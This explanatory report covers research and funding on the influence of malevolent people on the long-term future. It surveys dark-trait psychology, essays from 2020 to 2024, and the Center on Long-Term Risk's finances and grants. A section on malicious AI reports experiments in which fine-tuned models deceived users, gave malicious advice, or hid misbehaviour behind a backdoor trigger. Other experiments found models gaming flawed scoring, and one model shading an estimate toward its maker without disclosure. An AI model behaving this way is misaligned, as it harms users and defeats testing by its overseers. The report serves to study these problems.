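# Research and funding to reduce the influence of malevolent people on the long-term future

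## What malevolent influence means and how neglect is judged

Research on malevolent influence is a small field within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It studies the damage that cruel, callous or power-hungry individuals could do to the long-term future, above all if they gain control of advanced AI. The field began with Althaus and Baumann's 2020 essay *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, which counts permanent world rule by such a person as an existential risk, the same class of danger as human extinction. Staff at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, write in *Risks from malevolent actors* that work on the problem could be among the best ways of improving the long-term future, and that they know of very little of it.

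Any answer depends on what malevolence is, and on how effective altruists decide that a problem gets less attention than it should.

### Malevolence and the dark traits

*What is malevolence?*, a later essay by Althaus and co-writers, defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue, or fail to value, the well-being of others. This definition covers both a ruler who enjoys cruelty and one who does not care how many people a policy kills.

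Psychologists usually approach the subject through four traits called the dark tetrad. In *Screening for Dark Personalities*, Paulhus and colleagues (2020) built a questionnaire covering all four, in which people rate how far they agree with each of 28 statements. The sample statements below appear in *Psychometric Examination of the Proposed Specifiers for Conduct Disorder Self-Report (PSCD)*, a study of Brazilian adults who took the questionnaire.

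| Trait | What it involves | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | An inflated sense of one's own importance and a strong need for admiration | "People see me as a natural leader" |
| Machiavellianism | Manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with little concern for morality | "It's not wise to let people know your secrets" |
| Psychopathy | Callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy or guilt | "People often say I'm out of control" |
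| Sadism | Pleasure in causing or watching the suffering of others | "Watching a fist-fight excites me" |

Psychopathy and sadism can lead to the same act for different reasons. According to Paulhus and colleagues, psychopaths are indifferent to other people's suffering and may use cruelty to get what they want, while sadists find cruelty rewarding in itself.

People who score high on one of the four traits tend to score high on the others. Among 660 Canadian students who took the questionnaire, the correlations between the traits ran from 0.20 to 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler infer a general dark factor, or D, from such correlations. In the University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*, Zettler likens D to general intelligence, which psychologists infer because people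 who do well on one kind of intelligence test usually do well on others. A person high in D pursues their own benefit while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, and holds beliefs that justify doing so. In online surveys of more than 2,500 people, the three psychologists found this common core in nine traits, including egoism and spitefulness.

Some psychologists don't accept that one factor best summarizes the four traits. Paulhus and colleagues prefer to keep the traits separate and place them under Honesty-Humility, a broad dimension in a rival model of personality. Both sides agree that the traits overlap, so the dispute barely affects the argument about power. It matters more for screening leaders, because a single score can hide the difference between a vain person and a sadistic one.

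All these traits lie on a continuum, and most people have some of them. *What is malevolence?* (Althaus et al.) reports figures from a public dataset of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries who answered a short questionnaire on D. Nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% said they would take a punch if it meant someone they disliked would get two. These answers suggest that wanting to hurt somebody is common, but they are poor evidence of how many people are dangerous, because each is a response to a single statement and a respondent may have had a murderer or an abusive parent in mind.

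Diagnoses such as "narcissist" or "psychopath" depend on a partly arbitrary cutoff along the continuum. In one survey of 43,093 American adults, 6.2% had narcissistic personality disorder if at least one of their symptoms had to disrupt their work or social life, but only 1.0% did if every symptom that counted towards the diagnosis had to cause distress or impairment. Both figures exclude narcissists whose symptoms cause them no trouble, though such people may be well placed to rise. For this reason, Althaus and co-writers use "malevolent actor" as shorthand for someone whose traits make seriously harmful conduct much more likely than it is for most people, not for a separate kind of person. They think malevolent people can hold sincere ideals, and point out that Stalin repeatedly risked prison for the communist cause.

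### How advanced AI changes the danger

Malevolent people have ruled countries before. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, could remove limits that held back even the worst of them.

The first of those limits is the need for willing helpers. Stalin needed policemen, clerks and soldiers to arrest and starve people. Such helpers can desert, work slowly or plot against their ruler, as German officers did when they tried to kill Hitler in July 1944. A ruler whose AI systems did the policing, fighting and paperwork would depend on far fewer people, perhaps none.

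Death also limits the harm a dictator can do. Althaus and Baumann observe that Khrushchev kept Stalin's Marxist-Leninist ideology but did much less harm. They ask the reader to imagine Hitler or Stalin with a general AI that reliably does what its owner wants and with mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a brain into a computer. A ruler who ran as software would not have to age or hand power to a successor. Uploading may never be developed, but a ruler could get part of the same effect by ordering loyal AI systems to enforce the ruler's wishes after death.

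The last difference is scale. Torture and imprisonment have always required guards, buildings and time for each victim. Nobody knows whether software can suffer, but if it can, a person with enough computing power could create victims by copying them. Althaus and Baumann add that nobody would be left to restrain a permanent world ruler with sadistic tendencies.

Much of this is conjecture, and Althaus and Baumann call their scenarios speculative. They also describe the evidence that malevolent leaders raise broader risks, such as war and extremism, as fairly weak, partly because historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm. *What is malevolence?* relies less on history. Althaus and co-writers reason that malevolent traits are common enough to create a real chance that someone who controls transformative AI will behave malevolently, even if the people in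 control are only about as malevolent as the general population. In a further step that the first doesn't depend on, they argue that the chance is higher than this, because dark traits seem to go with wanting power and with getting it.

### Longtermism and suffering risks

Most people who work on this problem are longtermists, who believe that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* defends this view with simplified arithmetic. At one generation per century, 100 million more years on a habitable Earth would hold a million generations, so anything that affects all of them could matter far more than something that affects only people now alive. Existing institutions neglect those future people because they cannot vote or buy things.

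Longtermists care most about events with permanent effects. An existential risk, as 80,000 Hours staff use the term, threatens the permanent loss of civilisation's potential, either because humanity dies out or because a worse future becomes locked in. A malevolent ruler who can never be removed is an example of lock-in.

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a UK charity that researches how to reduce s-risks from advanced AI. According to its *Transparency* page, it began in 2013, operated as a project of the Swiss Effective Altruism Foundation, and became independent at the end of 2021. On its *About us* page, its staff state a suffering-focused ethic, which gives the prevention of suffering, especially extreme suffering, priority over other moral aims. They hold that large amounts of happiness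 cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering, and their concern extends to animals and possible artificial minds.

Moral outlook affects how bad a malevolent ruler seems. Someone whose main fear is the loss of a flourishing future may see extinction and permanent tyranny as roughly equal disasters. Someone focused on reducing suffering would consider a sadist's permanent rule worse than almost anything else. Althaus and Baumann nonetheless argue that keeping malevolent people out of power is good on almost any moral view.

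### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists compare problems by three factors: how much is at stake, how far extra effort helps, and how little effort there is already. Holden Karnofsky developed the approach around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a formula in late 2014. EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference page on the movement's main discussion site, gives the three factors as ratios:

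- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- Neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness affects the result because an extra dollar increases a small budget by a larger percentage than it does a large one.

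In an invented example of how a small budget affects the result, three problems each receive an extra $10,000. The problems are equally important, in that solving 1% of any of them does 10,000 units of good.

| Problem | Current yearly budget | Increase from $10,000 | Share solved if the budget doubles | Share solved by $10,000 | Good done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001% | 1 unit |
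| B | $1 million | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 100 units |
| C | $1 million | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1 unit |

Problem B has a hundredth of problem A's budget, and the same donation does a hundred times as much good there. Problem C is as neglected as B, but extra effort achieves so little on C that a donation there does no more good than one to A. If extra effort on C achieved nothing, the donation would do no good, however small C's budget.

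80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores the factors on a scale where every two points represent a factor of ten, so the scores are added rather than multiplied. On that scale, A gets 6 for neglectedness and 4 for tractability, B gets 10 and 4, and C gets 10 and 0. C's tiny budget gives it four more points than A for neglectedness, but it gets four fewer for tractability.

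The formula assumes diminishing returns, meaning that people take the best opportunities first and later money achieves less. This holds only if there were good opportunities to begin with, so 80,000 Hours staff treat neglect as a good sign only when others ignore a problem for bad reasons, such as not valuing the people affected. Ageing, they note, has few dedicated researchers partly for a better reason, which is that many scientists think it very hard to slow. But they also argue that a problem hardly anyone has tried to solve may prove easier than people think, and that the first money spent on it helps show whether it is. This argument applies with some force to work on malevolent influence because the field is so young.

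The importance of a problem depends on values as well as facts. Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree widely about how bad permanent rule by a sadist would be if one of them gives priority to reducing suffering.

### Dedicated and adjacent work

How neglected this problem appears depends on which existing work is counted. Dedicated work has the stated purpose of reducing the influence of malevolent actors on the long-term future. Adjacent work has another stated purpose but would also reduce that influence. Securing AI models against theft is adjacent work, for example, because a malevolent person might steal one. Legal work to defend the separation of powers is also adjacent.

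The two terms correspond to what 80,000 Hours staff call direct and indirect effort. Their example is again ageing, where little money goes directly to preventing the causes, yet biomedical researchers working on other questions probably account for most of the progress. The staff usually count only direct effort under neglectedness and account for indirect effort under tractability, because doubling the direct effort will solve less of the problem if people with other aims have already tried most of the promising ideas.

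The gap between the two counts is likely to be wide for malevolence. EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* describes malevolence as a risk factor that makes many other dangers worse, rather than a distinct kind of risk. A malevolent leader does harm through wars, repression or reckless use of technology, and many people already work against these. Althaus and Baumann themselves say that much of political science and political philosophy is about keeping power out of the wrong hands.

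The line also guards against making small causes look better than they are. 80,000 Hours staff warn that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a person must use the same definition to judge importance and neglectedness. An advocate who counts every harm of a world dictatorship as the stakes, but only research on dark traits as the existing effort, has measured two different problems. Existing effort can also be undercounted, because some group may be working on a problem unnoticed. Unless they have searched thoroughly, the staff therefore assume that at least $1 million already goes to any problem.

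The stated purpose of the work decides most borderline cases, sometimes even when its subject suggests a different answer. Paulhus and colleagues measure the traits that worry Althaus and Baumann, but they do so to understand personality, so their work counts as adjacent. CLR is a harder case. Its researchers now study spitefulness, sadism and similar traits in large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They use terms from the study of malevolent people, but they aim to keep such traits out of AI systems, so this work also counts as adjacent.

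## The research since 2020

Dedicated work on malevolent people consists of a handful of essays posted online between April 2020 and October 2024. The essays contain no original experiments and instead apply findings from history and psychology to a future with advanced AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity that funded the first essay, now studies malicious traits in AI systems instead.

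### The 2020 essay

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) paid for David Althaus's work on *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, a 2020 essay he wrote with Tobias Baumann. Baumann had already written a 2019 article on risk factors for s-risks, which is listed on CLR's *Research* page. In the 2020 essay, Althaus and Baumann treat malevolent leaders as one such factor and ask whether keeping such people out of power would improve the long-term future.

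Althaus and Baumann begin their argument with Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin turned on old comrades and gave detailed instructions for torture. Hitler ordered the men who plotted against him in 1944 to be hanged with piano wire and, according to his minister Albert Speer, repeatedly watched the film of their deaths. All three built personality cults. Althaus and Baumann see in this behavior the sadism, callousness and narcissism of the dark tetrad.

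They argue that such people often reach the top. They add Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Pol Pot and several others to the list of malevolent dictators, and suggest that dark traits may be more common among business, military and political leaders than among other people. Narcissists and Machiavellians tend to crave power and fame. Dark traits may also help people win power, especially in a revolution or a lawless state, where people unwilling to murder and betray are at a disadvantage. Everyone on a list of dictators reached power, so the list shows only that malevolent people can reach high office, not how strong this tendency is.

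Althaus and Baumann think these traits probably helped to cause many of the atrocities, though extremist ideology and political collapse are the obvious alternative explanations. They accept that ideologies have plausibly mattered much more to history than individual personalities, but argue that some autocrats, among them Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Juan Carlos I in Spain, used their power fairly well. They also cite surveys in which people high in dark traits were more willing to support political violence, so character may partly explain which ideology a person adopts. Psychologists regard psychopathy as a strong predictor of homicide, and Althaus and Baumann think a trait that helps cause violent crime probably helps cause many large atrocities too.

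The comparison with murder is weaker than it looks, since a murderer can act alone while a dictator needs thousands of helpers with ordinary personalities. The example of the benign autocrats is also weak, because historians may judge a leader's character by the results. Althaus and Baumann also favor working on personality because, by their estimate, tens of millions of people already fight dangerous ideologies or defend the rule of law, and have probably taken the best opportunities there. This is a reason to put extra effort into personality only if personality makes a real difference.

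The longtermist case also requires that the harm last. Althaus and Baumann conjecture that malevolent leaders would make great-power wars, AI arms races, global totalitarianism and reckless decisions in a crisis more likely, and weaken public institutions. In one study they cite, US presidents who scored higher for altruism were less likely to use military force, but this result is fragile because the United States has had only a few dozen presidents. Because the evidence is weak, Althaus and Baumann are only somewhat confident in these links. They add that nobody can know what would have happened without a given dictator. The Second World War, for instance, may have made the world more stable by leading to the United Nations.

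Advanced technology increases the harm that malevolent leaders could do. The most extreme scenario in the essay is permanent rule by one dictator, but others don't require a world ruler. A malevolent head of an AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs, and might release a system that nobody can control. Malevolent leaders would also be more willing to make threats and less willing to compromise, so their conflicts would escalate more often. AI systems that picked up their habits could behave the same way. These scenarios matter most to longtermists but have the least evidence behind them, because no ruler has yet had such technology.

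Althaus and Baumann doubt that people would recognise a malevolent leader in time. They quote Churchill's remark that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler but that he, Churchill, was not wrong about Stalin. In their view, psychologists mostly study impulsive criminals, whereas the most dangerous people control themselves, hide their malevolence and never come before a therapist or a judge.

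They propose research on malevolence, manipulation-proof measures for screening leaders, and political reforms that reduce instability and polarisation. They also propose checks on the people who supervise the training of powerful AI or become the first uploaded minds. If parents ever choose their children's genes, they would favour selection against psychopathy and sadism, but they think it is too early to promote this in public.

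### How a malevolent person could gain control of AGI

Althaus and Baumann said little about how a malevolent person would get hold of a powerful AI. *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) lists the ways this could happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do almost any intellectual task a person can. The document follows a longer forum post, which came out of a few weeks of reading and thinking funded by the Existential Risk Alliance.

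Buhler imagines a leading AI lab with good intentions and a rival developer with bad ones. The rival might be a whole lab or one person working in a bedroom. A catastrophe of this kind can happen only if humanity develops AGI and one of the routes below then succeeds.

| Route | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Rival developer | A malevolent group builds its own AGI, either unaided or with secrets stolen from the leading lab, and no other AGI overpowers it at once |
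| Insider | A decisive employee of the leading lab, or an official with coercive power over it, gives its AGI destructive aims |
| Attacker | An outsider takes control of the leading lab's AGI in a way that nobody can undo |
| Milder aims that grow worse | Someone whose aims would not cause a catastrophe by themselves tries to give them to an AGI, and the result is far worse than that person intended |

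Milder aims could grow worse in several ways. Some researchers have proposed building AI that pursues what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, which might make a cruel person's wishes crueller. The AI might also adopt a distorted version of the person's aims. Or the person might attack a benevolent AGI by reversing its goals, so that it reduces the welfare its makers wanted it to promote. Such an attack would be catastrophic only if the original goals gave weight to well-being, and more weight the more individuals there were.

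Buhler thinks much the same scheme also applies to the danger that a malevolent person's influence could leave an AGI spiteful or unforgiving, and therefore prone to destructive conflict with other AI systems.

All the conditions along a single route must hold, so their probabilities multiply. An insider has to be malevolent, reach a decisive post, get past colleagues and succeed in changing the AGI's aims. If each step had a one-in-ten chance once the earlier steps had happened, the route would have a one-in-10,000 chance. Each alternative route adds to the total. Four independent routes with a 1% chance each would give a total chance of about 3.9%, and closing one completely would still leave about 3%. These figures are invented, as Buhler assigned no probabilities and the forum post leaves that to later research.

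The scheme helps show which safeguards would work against which people. Better security blocks theft and outside attacks but doesn't constrain the head of the lab, and a personality test for staff wouldn't stop a thief. The forum post's main governance question is whether the usual AI governance work, which mostly aims to prevent carelessness and bad decisions, would also stop people who want to do harm.

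One reason for doubt is that malevolent people are more likely than careless ones to try to make their values permanent. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, but the old religion gradually returned after his death. A ruler with AGI might have prevented that. On the other hand, ordinary security would stop many malevolent people regardless of their motives. A common criminal who steals a lab's secrets and sells them to a malevolent buyer may be a more likely danger than a malevolent hacker.

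The post also raises the questions of who will hold the decisive positions in AI, which traits beyond the dark tetrad matter in those positions, and whether publicity about the danger could give somebody ideas. It takes no firm view on whether to focus on malevolence, because the arguments against seemed potentially as strong as those in favour.

### Two essays on what to measure and where

In April 2024 Jamie Harris published the case for developing manipulation-proof measures of malevolence. Harris, who ran an organisation that searches for talented people, had seen little progress on malevolence since 2020 and was more optimistic about such measures than anyone Harris had spoken to, partly because governments already use security clearances and lie detectors. Harris offered no new measure but described in some detail how institutions could use one. Political parties, government departments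 and AI labs could test people when they hire, promote or review them, and a bad result could either rule a candidate out or just inform the manager's decision. Harris suggested starting with organisations close to effective altruism, partly because programmes that offer money and prestige attract people who exaggerate their altruism. The essay was deliberately one-sided and aimed to make the best optimistic case.

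Kenneth Diao's *Reimagining Malevolence*, a 2024 primer cited in *What is malevolence?*, discusses which traits to look for. Diao separates callousness, a lack of concern for other people, from antagonism, an active wish to harm them. Antagonism can be reactive, as in revenge, or instrumental, as when someone hurts a person to rob them. Diao treats sadism as an extreme form of instrumental antagonism, in which the gain is pleasure.

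Diao gives Reinhard Heydrich, one of the chief organisers of the Holocaust, as an example of callousness without much antagonism. Heydrich joined the Nazi party because his fiancée persuaded him and he had few other prospects, and Diao finds ambition and coldness in his life but little sign of rage or vengefulness. Diao allows that there may be few stories of Heydrich's malice because he is less famous than Hitler or Stalin. If Diao is right about him, a test mainly for cruelty would miss officials who do enormous harm because they don't care, though one biography cannot show how common such people are.

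### How common malevolent traits are

In October 2024, Althaus, Chi Nguyen and Clare Harris published *What is malevolence?*, in which they tried to estimate how many people have worrying levels of these traits. Nguyen began the project in late 2020 with two research assistants, including Harris, and then moved on to other work. Althaus resumed it in mid-2023, partly because recent events had given further evidence that malevolent people can have an outsized influence.

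The writers collected figures for the general population and then considered how people in power might differ from it. They chose this method partly because publicly assessing the personalities of particular leaders has political and social drawbacks. The table gives their main figures. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Trait or answer | People studied | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
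| Psychopathy, by any test | 11,497 adults in 16 samples from Western countries | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| Psychopathy, by the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised | Adults in the general population | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder | Adults in several countries | 1.9% | 0.1–5.6% |
| Average of 4 or more out of 5 on a dark factor (D) questionnaire | Visitors to the website DarkFactor.org | About 3% | – |
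| Would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them | More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries | 16.7% | – |

Althaus and co-writers summarise the figures for the two diagnoses as at least about 2% each, though the ranges are wide and two of them reach zero or close to it. The figures depend heavily on the test. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour, so a cold, manipulative person who is not impulsive can fall below its threshold. The writers worry most about people who are never convicted of anything, so they consider the 4.5% figure more relevant. The share was 12.9% in samples from certain occupations, but these included advertising workers and purchasing staff as well as managers and executives, so it is a poor guide to the share among heads of government or AI companies.

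The 3% figure comes from people who chose to take a test of their own dark traits on a website, so it may not hold for the general population. Some may take the test out of vanity and others because they worry about themselves, while people who never think about their own character may not take it at all. This self-selection could make the figure too high or too low. More than two million people have taken the test, which makes the figure precise for the site's visitors but doesn't remove the bias.

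The writers acknowledge the bias but think the visitors are plausibly more representative than most samples in psychology, which often consist of students or paid online participants. One sample from the site included people from over 100 countries, with an average age of 30 and nearly equal numbers of men and women. Even a sample that matches the public in age and sex can differ from it in the trait being studied.

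The answers about making people suffer come from a separate dataset. It includes weights that correct for differences between the respondents and each country's population, but the writers reported the raw percentages for simplicity. They also considered that some people pick extreme answers as a joke or don't take the question literally. If 4% of all respondents had agreed insincerely, nearly 13% would still have agreed sincerely. The writers expect more people to hide cruel wishes than to invent them, so they think the true figure may be higher.

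Rare traits can matter a lot when several people share control of something dangerous. If 2% of the population had worrying traits and ten randomly chosen people controlled a powerful AI, the chance that at least one of them had such traits would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With 50 people it would be about 64%. But each person in a larger group would be less able to do harm alone, so the larger group is not necessarily more dangerous.

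Althaus and colleagues think the people who control AI will be more malevolent than average. They cite a study in which candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on D than German students, on a scale from 1 to 5. Candidates and students differ in many other ways, and the candidates rated themselves on only six questions. In another German study, researchers questioned 1,526 adults in 2013 and again in 2015. Those who scored higher on the admiration-seeking side of narcissism were slightly more likely to be supervising other people two years later, though narcissists may exaggerate their position at work.

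However, impulsive psychopaths are more likely than other people to end up in prison or homeless, and people with a clinical disorder are typically less likely to gain or keep power. The writers therefore use the diagnoses only as a clue to how many people have similar traits without those disadvantages.

Althaus and co-authors knew of almost no published studies that examine malevolent human traits from a longtermist perspective, though they thought this might soon change. Such studies still appear to be rare in 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists 140 research outputs up to that year, and the only one about malevolent people is the 2020 essay, though an isolated study may exist elsewhere. Psychologists continue to publish on dark traits, but mostly to explain personality, crime, careers or voting. A later longtermist essay is about ideological fanaticism rather than malevolence.

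### From malevolent people to malicious AI

Althaus and Baumann warned in 2020 that AI systems might develop behaviour resembling malevolence if it proved useful in training. CLR's researchers have since made this one of their main subjects. Three of them wrote in 2023 about making AI systems less likely to be spiteful. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* (2024) proposed identifying the properties that make AI systems more likely to contribute to s-risks and testing existing models for them. It focused mainly on suffering that AI agents might deliberately cause during a conflict with one another.

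The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, which Niels Warncke wrote in 2026, superseded it. The 2026 agenda covers how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness arise in large language models, with or without a conflict, and how developers could prevent them. In this research, a persona is a set of tendencies that occur together in the text a model learns from. Training that strengthens one tendency may strengthen the others, much as people who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the rest. This matters because developers can train a model in only a limited number of situations and must hope it behaves well in others.

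In *A Case for Model Persona Research* (Center on Long-Term Risk, December 2025), Warncke, Riché and Tan argue that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both existential risks and s-risks. The concern with s-risks, according to Warncke's agenda, is that if developers fail to give AI the right goals, an AI that wants to hurt people would be worse than one that is indifferent to them.

The best-known experiment in this line of work is on emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from one narrow task to many others. Jan Betley, Warncke and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and other models on examples in which the assistant wrote insecure computer code without warning the user. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the models sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and deceived users. In the version *Nature* published in 2026,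 the rate of such answers reached 50% in some cases.

The researchers also changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. Models trained on these examples did not show the wider misbehaviour, so the insecure code alone could not have caused it. In another variation, a model misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

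CLR's list includes two further experiments from 2025 in which the training examples were harmless. Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand small tasks, such as writing poetry, in which the assistant exploited flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. After this training, GPT-4.1 produced fantasies about establishing a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. Anders Cairns Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. On average, 15.9% of its answers to standard test questions were misaligned.

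Researchers have had some success preventing this. Daniel Tan and colleagues developed inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leave it out when people use the model. In a simple demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. The method also reduced emergent misalignment.

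Work in 2026 exposed some limits. In a February post that also appears in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Publications*, Riché and Warncke found that a model can tie what it learns to the exact wording of the training instruction, so good traits weaken along with bad ones when that wording is absent. Rephrasing the instructions restored the good traits but allowed more of the bad ones. In a later experiment, a team including Riché mixed in safe examples under various ordinary instructions, which reduced the unwanted behaviour to the level of a model trained on clean data.

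Some of the research has moved further from malice. Betley and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 how likely the AI boom was to collapse, for a user considering investing in an AI company. The model gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and it mostly did not disclose that the company had affected its estimate.

These experiments provide good evidence that narrow training can make a model behave badly in general, but much less evidence about sadism, because a model can encourage poisoning without having any stable wish to see people suffer. In 2024, Althaus and co-writers listed questions for future research, including whether dark traits go together in language models as they do in people.

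This CLR agenda is related to work on malevolent people but is not about them. It mentions powerful humans only briefly, as an example of how much suffering such traits can cause. None of its experiments bears on who gains power or how to recognise a malevolent person. Its prevention methods would also do little against such a person, because they help developers who want a well-behaved model, and someone who wanted a cruel one could leave them out. CLR's only other current agenda is about bargaining between AI systems.

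### The number of publications and authors

Six pieces of writing since 2020 count as dedicated research on malevolent people: the essay by Althaus and Baumann, Buhler's forum post and its sequel, one essay each by Jamie Harris and Diao, and *What is malevolence?* Seven people wrote them, and only Althaus and Buhler worked on more than one. All six appeared online rather than in academic journals. The count excludes the essay on ideological fanaticism and pages that only summarise the problem, such as the 80,000 Hours profile, and it may miss minor posts. By comparison, CLR's list contains 15 outputs on model personas.

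## Who has paid for the work

CLR funded Althaus's work on the 2020 essay, and the Existential Risk Alliance funded Buhler's forum post. No other organisation is known to have paid for dedicated work on malevolent people, and it is unclear who, if anyone, paid for the other four publications.

Much more money comes from donors who name malevolent people as a concern, or whose grants would help against them indirectly. A donor's motive alone does not make a grant dedicated to this problem. Someone might pay for better computer security at AI companies to thwart a future dictator, but the engineers would do the same work for a donor worried about ordinary thieves. If motive were enough, a project could change category whenever a new donor took over its funding.

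### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a registered charity, so its finances are public. The figures below up to 2024 come from the *Financial history* from the Charity Commission for England and Wales, and the 2025 figures come from CLR's *2025 Budget*.

| Period | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | £3.38 million | £1.72 million |
| 2023 | £3.04 million | £2.01 million |
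| 2024 | £2.31 million | £2.36 million |
| 2025 (planned) | £1.97 million | £1.50 million |

The drop in 2025 is smaller than it looks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) includes £602,134 for rent and maintenance of an office that CLR gave up at the end of the year. CLR planned to spend £138,240 on rent in 2025. The 2025 total also leaves out depreciation and the CLR Fund, which makes grants to outsiders. Planned staff costs for 2025 were about £836,000, close to the £856,649 spent in 2024.

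The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) ran short of money at the end of 2022. It cut its original 2023 budget by 30%, and its staff took voluntary pay cuts, so that its reserves would last six months. Planned gross salaries fell by about a third, from £1,068,070 in its *Budget* for 2022 to £718,366 in its *Budget* for 2023.

The shortage soon passed. CLR had planned for an income of about £2.06 million in 2023 and received £3.04 million, which left a surplus of about £1 million. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget* for 2024, its staff planned to spend between £2.26 million and £2.97 million that year. CLR ended 2024 with £2.52 million in the bank. Lack of money might explain why CLR started nothing new on malevolent people in early 2023, but it cannot explain why it has started nothing new since.

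The Center on Long-Term Risk depends on a few institutions. It lists Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland among its institutional donors. Grants supplied about 92% of its donated income in 2024, and other donations came to £172,252. A change in its donors' priorities could therefore affect its research quickly.

Since the 2020 essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has put its money into other subjects. Its *Annual report and financial statements* (2022) covers three research programmes. Most of the effort went into the first, on conflict between AI systems. The second was about a form of cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, and the third was a broad programme on how to reduce suffering in the long-term future, which could have included malevolent people. But none of the five examples of research in the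 2024 report is about them, and CLR's plans for 2025 do not mention them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR) current plans are also at most adjacent to work on malevolent people, as are its experiments on spite in AI systems. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), CLR asked for $400,000 to reach its target budget for 2026. It wanted to hire one to three researchers for experiments on AI personas, one researcher to study when it is safe to intervene against s-risks, and a community coordinator. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute have also given grants for CLR's unpublished experiments on what makes AI systems spiteful.

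CLR once paid for the founding essay, but its yearly budget is a poor measure of spending on work about malevolent people. Counting all of it would overstate the amount by about £2 million a year.

### The CLR Fund's 46 grants

The Center on Long-Term Risk's CLR Fund is the most likely place to find small grants for work dedicated to this topic, because it exists to support outside research on s-risks and often pays individuals. Three managers decide on applications by simple majority. The center's *CLR Fund* page lists all 46 grants from September 2018 to March 2026, which total $1,391,501, £190,655 and €2,500, or about $1.6 million at $1.25 to the pound.

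| Type of grant | Number | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 25 | $780,000 |
| University study | 12 | $690,000 |
| Time off from teaching | 4 | $130,000 |
| Career support | 5 | $30,000 |

None of the 46 grant titles mentions malevolent people, dictators or dark traits. The largest grant, $251,060, went to the University of Michigan for research on game theory and bargaining. Many of the others supported work on cooperation between AI systems or on decision theory. Of the 46 grants, 37 were first paid after the 2020 essay appeared.

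The closest matches are grants for research on AI systems:

- £9,000 to Timothy Chan in July 2024 for tests of how punitive AI models are
- $1,300 to Anders Cairns Woodruff in October 2025 for research on emergent misalignment
- £3,200 to Niels Warncke in May 2024 for a joint project with CLR staff, before Warncke led CLR's work on AI personas

One grant's title is too vague to classify. In February 2026 Matt Hampton received $5,000 to model "the conditions required for specific harmful scenarios". The scenarios could involve malevolent people, since Buhler's work similarly listed the conditions for a malevolent person to cause a catastrophe with AGI, but they could equally involve AI systems in conflict. Even if the grant was dedicated to work on malevolence, it is 0.3% of what the fund has paid out.

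A grant's title may not show its full purpose, especially when the grant supports a person's studies. Three recipients are anonymous, though two used their grants for university courses and the third for time to think about a career. The fund's managers published long explanations for most grants before 2022, and none of these mentions research on malevolent people as a reason. The list also appears complete, since the ten grants dated 2024 total about £134,000, close to the £138,598 that CLR reported for that year's grants and recommendations together.

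The managers knew about the subject. Tobias Baumann, co-writer of the 2020 essay, was one of the managers for all 26 grants from June 2022 onwards, and Chi Nguyen, who helped to write *What is malevolence?*, was a manager for eight of them. They could only choose among the people who applied, so the lack of grants for such work may mean that nobody suitable proposed it.

The fund has sometimes paid for work outside its main priorities. Four grants, totaling about $123,000, mention wild animals in their titles. When the managers gave $39,200 to the Wild Animal Initiative in 2019, they wrote that wild-animal welfare research did not contribute to their main priorities, and that they approved the grant partly because they had plenty of money at the time. A good proposal on malevolent people would have been closer to the fund's purpose.

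### Macroscopic Ventures

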